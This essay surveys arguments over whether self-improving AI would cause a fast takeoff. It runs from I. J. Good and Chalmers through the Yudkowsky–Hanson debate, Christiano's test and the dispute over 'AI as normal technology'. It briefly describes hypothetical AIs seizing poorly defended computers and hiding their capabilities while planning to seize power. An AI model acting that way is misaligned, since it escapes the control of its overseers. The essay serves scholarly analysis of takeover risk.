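# The claim that self-improving AI will cause a fast takeoff

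## I. J. Good's 1965 argument and what it assumes

Some AI researchers and philosophers expect that once AI systems can design better AI systems, machine abilities will quickly grow far beyond human abilities. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. They call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond people a takeoff, and a takeoff is fast if it is too quick for institutions to react. Writers differ on how quick that is, from hours to about a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days and called a takeoff over months or years "moderate", as David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

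The claim combines three questions that can have different answers: whether AI speeds up AI research, whether each improvement then brings the next one sooner, and whether fast progress inside a laboratory means sudden change outside it. AI tools might double the pace of a laboratory's research without creating a feedback loop that increases it further. Even if there were such a loop, hospitals, courts and factories might still take years to use the results.

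Current versions of the claim are mostly about software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It focuses on software because developers can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

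### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician and statistician. During the Second World War he worked under Alan Turing on German naval codes at Bletchley Park, where the two discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess, as Good told David Banks in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996). He later helped found modern Bayesian statistics, spent eleven years in British signals intelligence and became a professor at Virginia Tech in 1967. He also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009).

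Turing had the conclusion before Good did. In 1951 he thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good supplied a mechanism. Around 1959 IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network, and he told Banks that this work, together with a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, provoked him to write *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Much of the paper is a theory of how the brain works, and Good guessed in it that the first such machine would probably "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument that made it famous takes up only a few sentences:

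1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

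The argument begins with a machine that is already far more intelligent than people. Good had a separate reason for thinking it would be easy to get there from a machine of human ability. He considered it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes the passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good's estimate is a guess about engineering costs, and nothing in the definition of ultraintelligence supports it.

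### What the usual quotation leaves out

Most readers meet the argument as a single quoted paragraph, and the quotation often omits the last clause, which makes Good's claim in step 5 conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI, a research institute that has worked on the idea for years, leaves the clause out of its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, and MacTutor's biography of Good, *Irving John Good*, omits it too. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it in *The coming technological singularity* (1993). Omitting the clause makes Good seem like a plain enthusiast, because it removes his concession that people may not know how to control such a machine and may have to hope that it will explain.

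People quoting the paper tend to leave out two other lines. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which counts against his sense of timing, but his argument concerns what would follow once the machine existed.

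Barrat also reports that Good came to doubt his opening line about survival. When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted an autobiographical note, written in the third person, that was not read at the ceremony. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good died. In it, Good writes that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

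The story rests on that one document, which only Barrat reports. MacTutor confirms the award, but neither it nor the Virginia Tech obituary mentions a change of mind. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* carries a text from 1995, which is too early to include one. Barrat is also careless with small facts. He says Good was born in 1915 and worked in Hut 18, while Virginia Tech gives 1916 and Hut 8. In Barrat's favour, the note repeats a phrase from the 1965 paper about man building "the deus ex machina in his own image". Virginia Tech reissued the paper in 2005 with "survival" unchanged, but that doesn't show what Good had come to think.

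So the quotation is probably genuine, but it is less of a reversal than Barrat suggests. Good wrote only that he suspected the word should change, and the worry was not new. The docility clause is from 1965, and Muehlhauser traces Good's interest in giving such machines human-friendly goals back to 1959.

### The missing premise

Good's argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4, which David Chalmers partly fills in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same holds for each machine that follows. This yields a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but intelligence can rise at every step without exploding. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to no more than about 21%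 above the starting point, even after infinitely many generations.

Good therefore needed a further premise, that designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. He did not state this premise in the famous paragraph, where he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument to make a premise of this kind explicit. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will be AI+; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.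 The second premise corresponds to the step Good made with his remark about double the cost. Chalmers supports it by arguing that engineers can keep improving almost any method of producing AI, including machine learning.

The argument depends most on its last premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks denying this thesis is perhaps the most promising way to resist the whole argument. It might fail, he says, because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, as in the 10%, 5%, 2.5% case, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system over a limited number of steps, say a hundred, provided those steps add up to superintelligence.

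A reader could accept all of Chalmers's reconstruction of Good's argument and still not expect a fast takeoff. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, and he concludes that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, more or less. He considers "within years" a reasonable guess for the final step, but the argument for that speed needs an extra premise, that the later systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

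He also notes that an explosion in one capacity leads to an explosion in another only if the two tend to increase together. A machine that became better at designing AI might also become better at science, but it is much less clear that it would gain wisdom or the other qualities people would want it to have.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives reasons to doubt the missing premise. He compares research to fishing in a pond without throwing anything back, where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The semiconductor industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only by enormously increasing spending and staff, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold. These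 examples give good reason to expect that improvements to AI will also get harder to find.

Thorstad's examples do not refute Good, however. His argument can still hold if improvements get harder to find, as long as the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's examples, the product of the research did not do further research; a new drug, for instance, does not discover other drugs. Judging Good's argument requires a numerical estimate of how the two rates compare.

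### A worked example

The returns to research, written *r*, is the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. "Quality" needs a unit, since Chalmers observed that his own argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. A common choice is how efficiently an AI algorithm uses training compute, the computing power used to train a model. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses this measure as its example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of Good's idea, also discussed the question of returns in a 2013 paper.

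Suppose that AI does all the research, that research speed is proportional to software quality, and that compute never limits the work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds a fuller model on similar assumptions, with compute fixed and research labour proportional to the level of software. For quality to double, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI doing the work is now twice as good and works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

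If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are these:

| *r* | New effort per doubling, relative to the previous doubling | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 40 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, even at *r* = 2, where each doubling takes about 40% more effort than the last but progress still accelerates. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where the growing difficulty and the growing ability cancel exactly and software keeps doubling once a year. Below that line, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Estimates of *r* for actual AI research are in dispute. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson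 (2025) read the evidence as suggesting that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

When *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings would take roughly 41 months in total. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good by then. Bostrom's 2014 model has the same kind of limit. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

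Such a date follows from the formula and should not be treated as a forecast. The formula holds *r* fixed however far the software has improved, which implies that the software can keep doubling forever. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out. The formula also assumes that compute never becomes a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process however much the others grow. This gets harder to believe as the doublings shorten, because the twentieth would have to take about twelve hours and the thirtieth about 23 minutes, including all the training runs and experiments. As a precedent, Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which continued growth of this type led to an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad also cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

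The early terms of the series are more informative than its limit. Ten doublings multiply quality about a thousandfold, and at *r* = 2 they take about 40 months, even if progress stops right afterwards. Like Chalmers's hundred steps, this requires the favourable condition to hold only for a while. The 40-month figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the first doubling takes 12 months. If it took ten years, the same ten doublings would take about 33 years, giving institutions a generation to react even though progress would be accelerating throughout.

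## The 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson

The most thorough debate about Good's missing premise, which concerns a rate, began in 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They had no measurements of that rate, so they argued from the evolution of the brain, the growth of the world economy and the history of invention. They exchanged a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

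Much of the debate was about whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky calls a fast takeoff inside one project "FOOM". The audience at Jane Street voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the first movers in farming and industry did. Yudkowsky argued that they would, and Hanson disagreed.

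### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky treated intelligence as a power to steer outcomes. He considered a mind powerful if it could hit small targets in a large space of possible futures or designs. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car would almost never produce a vehicle, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a lot of what he called optimization. Natural selection also optimizes, but it takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

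Yudkowsky then distinguished an optimizer from the things it produces. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not redesign natural selection. People invented writing, science and computers with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Even the scientific method only gives the brain instructions, without changing its design. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be different, he argued, because it would be improving the optimizer itself.

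In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. If the investment stays constant, the total returns grow linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the investor uses the returns to buy more bonds, the growth rate is proportional to the total, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay fixed, so he thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the researchers were improving too. He expected self-improvement either to peter out or to accelerate rapidly ("go FOOM"). He thought a gentle takeoff was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

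The middle ground between a fizzle and an explosion is wider than this suggests. In the worked example above, with a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings take about 14.5 years at *r* = 0.9 and about 7.7 years at *r* = 1.1, and both results fall in that middle ground. Yudkowsky argued in defence that human timescales are themselves a narrow range to land in. A week and a century feel very different to people, but for a processor running at two billion steps per second they are about 10^15 and 10^19 steps. This defence works only if processor speed sets the pace of research, and a faster mind would still have to wait a month for the result of a month-long experiment.

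Yudkowsky also compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each neutron can split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if the average number of new neutrons each one leads to, called *k*, is below 1, and grows if it is above 1. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the pile that Enrico Fermi's team brought to *k* = 1.0006 in Chicago in December 1942. Its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to watch it and shut it down, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

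Yudkowsky added that he did not intend the example as an argument by analogy. It still shows that a tiny change in *k* can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes, and AI research has slow rounds too, such as training runs.

*Hard Takeoff* describes how more computing power could cause a jump in an AI's self-improvement, much as adding uranium can make a nuclear pile self-sustaining without changing how any atom behaves. Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent more. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as effective, every later improvement would run on all the new hardware. He expected another jump once an AI understood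 AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's textbook.

Yudkowsky pictured a small team building the AI by combining published research with a few deep insights of its own, and he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the project. Hanson understood him to mean that such an AI could go from unimportant to taking over the world in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might first take some years to reach the critical point, and he wrote elsewhere in the debate that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument.

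### Hanson's case

Hanson also expected very fast growth. He counted three occasions when growth suddenly sped up and stayed faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. At Jane Street he said that each had made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he put the economy's current doubling time at fifteen years. He wrote that if past trends continue, the economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and may afterwards double "every few months or faster". Another hundredfold jump would have roughly that effect, cutting the doubling time from fifteen years to a little under two months.

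Hanson denied that one project would capture this growth. He said early humans displaced their rivals almost completely because the two groups had few ways to trade or share technology. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh "gained some advantage" from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. He attributed this decline in early movers' advantage mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, partly because they shared more standards.

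This fitted Hanson's view that building a useful tool usually takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He also thought that firms depend on one another's products, so when one firm gains, its suppliers gain too.

Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly architecture, the basic design of a mind, while Hanson thought it was mostly content, a huge stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from the people already in it and the many specific things they do. He thought an AI in a basement would likewise start far behind the rest of civilization.

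Hanson tested the idea of a local takeoff with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case to self-improving AI that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small AI project to do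 better.

### Self-improvement and the record of past growth

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer with part of the work but leaves the engineer's brain unchanged, whereas an AI could improve the part that does the thinking. This is a good reply to the example, but it doesn't establish that a mind would be good at redesigning itself. Hanson pointed out that an AI could have full access to its own design without the wisdom to make useful changes.

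Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the optimizer matter most, the biggest jumps in past growth should coincide with such changes, but he found that they mostly did not. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, for instance, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. When Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into his view, Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the optimizer to speed up growth if past ones had not.

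In a later post, Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of optimization. A new kind of wolf that used 10% more energy to hunt 20% better might replace the old kind, but the same prey would support fewer wolves. Hanson's question still weakens Yudkowsky's use of history, because a theory compatible with any record of growth gains no support from the actual record. Yudkowsky could reply that no earlier optimizer had been able to rewrite itself.

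Hanson's own use of history is also open to challenge. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth rates have jumped only three times, so one more new factor is unlikely to cause a jump. He called this evidence "useful if weak", which is fair for a pattern of three events. The inference also depends on self-improvement being a typical factor, which was the point in dispute. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the analogy that suits it. Hanson replied that economists had tested their categories on real cases of growth, while Yudkowsky had made up his own.

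Hanson's criticism of the mathematics was stronger. A model that includes only two things that speed each other up can easily produce growth that accelerates to infinity. Real economies contain many feedback loops like this, and Hanson observed that they usually add up to ordinary exponential growth. For a FOOM, the loop through AI design would have to be much stronger than everything holding it back. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think it might be, but he had no estimate of its strength.

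### Whether one project could keep its lead

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky separated the question of whether an AI could improve enormously from whether one project would achieve this alone. Hanson was willing to grant much of the claim that an AI could improve enormously.

On the second, Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which share about 95% of human DNA and have almost exactly the same brain areas. They have skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but they aren't better than people at any branch of science. He argued that a modest difference in brain architecture had left them unable to compete at all. He also said that AI projects of the time shared little of their work and tended to write their own code.

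Hanson's explanation was that language had let humans accumulate culture. He asked how many more advantages of that size were left to find, and Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. When Yudkowsky conceded that a FOOM could take two years, Hanson replied that the world might notice after the first year and have the second to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

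Hanson's argument was stronger on this point. The first successful AI project would compete with other projects that had similar machines and could read the same published research. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a change in design can matter a great deal, but chimpanzees could not copy the change.

Still, the speed of a takeoff affects how much a lead matters. If an AI's abilities doubled every week, a project eight weeks ahead would be 256 times as capable as its nearest rival. If they doubled once a year, it would be only about 11% more capable. Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff therefore depends heavily on the takeoff's speed, which he had not been able to establish.

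### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* made the disagreement more precise. Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence, and he borrowed *k* from the uranium pile to describe the possible answers:

- **Below one**, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each small gain costs exponentially more computing power, and millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one of them.
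- **Slightly above one**, there is "intelligence combustion". AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and the economy contributes more to AI research than any single AI does. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
- **Far above one**, there is an "intelligence explosion". An AI reinvests its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

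Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence for the last case from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder to find than the one before, later gains should have taken natural selection far longer. Yet *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. He concluded that, at least up to the human level, improvements to brains did not become drastically harder to find. He called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

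The dispute is about what happens above the human level, where there is no evidence. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could go well beyond people just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy with no idea how to make a car.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revived the case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021. Scott Alexander summarized the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

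Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander put the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of about 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a gradual takeoff would be far faster than current growth. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

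His main reason was that before anyone can build a transformative technology, someone can usually build a slightly worse version, which is already useful. An AI that is great at improving AI should therefore come after one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed that there might be a mediocre stage but thought it could last only a month or even an hour. He returned to the uranium pile, where *k* values of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same but produce completely different results.

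Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He noted that Codex, an AI tool for writing code, was probably already making AI research a little easier, but superintelligence had not followed within days. He thought Yudkowsky needed a specific reason to expect a long period in which better AI barely helps with research, followed by a sudden leap.

They also disagreed about chimpanzees and humans. Christiano argued that natural selection had not selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could suddenly produce large gains in both. Alexander compared this to a company with excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy gains early. This is a strong objection to using human evolution as evidence for a sudden leap in AI.

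Christiano's test also has a weakness, because world output depends on much more than AI's abilities. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep products such as self-driving cars off the roads long after they worked. An AI planning to seize power might also hide how capable it was. In either case, AI could improve steadily for years without world output doubling in four years, and the eventual change would look sudden in the economic figures.

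### What deep learning changed

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed DeepMind's new Go program as evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It did not need the knowledge people had built up over centuries, and its design was simpler than that of earlier versions. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being far too weak to beat a professional to being clearly superhuman.

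Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool was little evidence about what a broadly capable mind would require. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is an unusually favourable case, since its rules are fixed and a program can generate all the practice it needs. People had also made the improvements to AlphaGo. Yudkowsky took this to mean that progress could be very fast even without self-improvement, but it also means that AlphaGo did not test his main argument.

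Language models fit neither man's expectations well. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which supports Hanson's emphasis on content. But they do so through a general learning method, without the many specialized components that Hanson expected different firms to supply. Hanson had also been enthusiastic about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which Yudkowsky considered hopeless. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their predictions, says that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc and that Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of scanned human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

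In 2021 Yudkowsky said events had favored his side of the debate even more than he had predicted. He had not expected such simple designs to produce general abilities, or those abilities to grow so quickly with more compute. The reliance on compute was also a problem for his original scenario of a team in a basement, which could not easily obtain huge amounts of hardware. He now thought AI might reach or pass human level through scaling alone, without recursive self-improvement, and stay there for a while before any FOOM began.

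## The 2025 argument that the outside world sets the pace

By 2025 the dispute had shifted from how a mind might redesign itself toward what would happen if an AI company automated its own research. Two texts published within two weeks of each other that April gave opposite answers.

AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors at the AI Futures Project. In it, a leading American AI company automates its coding and then the rest of its research, and each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The takeoff lasts about a year, from automated coding to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" (quoted in Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity*, 2026). The authors revised their forecast in November 2026.

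The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the other text, the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. Such technologies transform societies over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that its effects will be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They mainly discuss whether fast progress in a laboratory means sudden change in the world, and spend much less time on whether AI can speed up its own development.

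### From a method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an AI method to its effects into four stages, each with its own speed limits. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan used software as the example:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
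| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization of software | Changes to organisations, rules and laws |

Early adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through an economy, along with the changes it requires in organisations, skills and law.

Their evidence is weakest for the invention of methods. They note that AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades, and they cite a study of 241 academic subjects that found new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Both examples concern human researchers, and little in the rest of the essay depends on them.

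The paper gives better evidence that products lag behind methods. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

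The argument about adaptation draws on the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

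### Why the later stages hold back the earlier ones

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers often need the results of using a product before they can improve it. Faster research may therefore not produce a steady supply of better methods for the rest of the economy to absorb, as it would if the four stages followed one another in sequence.

The main example is self-driving cars. Developers put cars on the road, collect data, and use it to improve the software. The better software can then handle harder conditions, which produce better data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop in a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose any number of practice games without harming anyone, but a car that makes mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand each round of driving only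 a little beyond the last. Cruise and Uber moved too fast. Cruise had its licence revoked and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Faster research might not help much when road testing takes most of the time. Suppose, hypothetically, that each round takes one month of engineering and eleven months of driving. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the round still takes 11.1 months. Even instant engineering would save only one month in twelve.

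Alexander disputes the eleven months in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He concludes that self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more data than people do, and he sees no reason why future AI should have the same weakness. This is a good objection about learning, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe. Serious accidents are rare, so measuring their frequency takes a great many miles, however quickly the software learned to drive.

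### Intelligence and power

A believer in a fast takeoff could reply that a superintelligent AI would find ways around all these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that calling an AI "superintelligent" confuses intelligence with power. They consider intelligence too poorly defined to measure on a single scale, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is one of those tools. They therefore think it is more useful to compare AI with people who use AI, and they don't think AI alone would be more intelligent.

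They allow for exceptions such as chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few important real-world tasks are like this. As a test of this view, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how accurate any forecast can be.

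Alexander compares intelligence to size, which also has no single scale. A snake can be longer than a person and still weigh less, but a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person. He thinks some future AI systems will be so far ahead of people that the difficulty of defining intelligence won't affect the comparison.

The distinction exposes a gap in the case for a fast takeoff, because an AI that can design a better AI does not necessarily own factories or have legal authority. But the distinction leaves open how many tasks are like chess. Mathematics may be like chess, since a computer can check a formal proof or a chess game without running an experiment in the outside world, while drugs and economic policies need such experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes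 problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about self-improvement

The original essay contains only a few sentences on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may be possible and might lead to "unbounded speedups in methods". They think it more likely that AI development will gradually become more automated, with no single moment at which the loop begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment. He says the curves in his group's model are continuous and become very steep.

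Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were more explicit that September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a better technical design does not remove the outside bottlenecks that companies face when they build and deploy powerful AI. They also thought the field was "nowhere close" to it, but said their thesis did not depend on this. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

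Narayanan and Kapoor's statement about bottlenecks combines a claim about deploying powerful AI with a claim about building it. The evidence from hospitals, factories and roads is mostly about deployment. A company could in principle have an extraordinarily capable system that few people outside it had used. To show that self-improvement could not build such a system, they would need to show that the research depends on something outside the laboratory. They begin to do this by arguing that developers will have to repeat the feedback loop in each sector, and that new scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, which societies will not let AI developers scale up quickly.

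Narayanan wrote about the subject again in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its own AI development. He warned that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither is the same as faster progress, recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He cited software engineering, where AI wrote nearly all the code for many teams, but they released software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users, and still needed engineers. He expected the same in AI research, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also worried that researchers who all rely on similar AI models would end up with similar ideas.

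In the same note, Narayanan took the possibility of a fully closed loop more seriously than he had in the 2025 essay. He considered the human bottleneck essential for keeping control of AI and thought a loop that ran without people could remove it. He called such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than the amount of compute a developer uses. He now treated self-improvement as a danger in its own right, though he still denied that it would necessarily produce superintelligence.

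### AI companies as their own first users

Alexander's main objection is that a takeoff does not need hospitals or courts to adopt AI. In his group's scenario, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, followed by the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can put a new model to work immediately. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would hardly affect a feedback loop that began inside one of them.

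He also argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious institutions. A hospital that wanted a tool such as Epic's had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors, but doctors started typing cases into ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to decide. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

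In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because, they wrote, his response "mostly talks past us". On adoption, they replied that "deployment is not diffusion", because millions of people can gain access to a new ability overnight and hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also noted that surveys of doctors' AI use count tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

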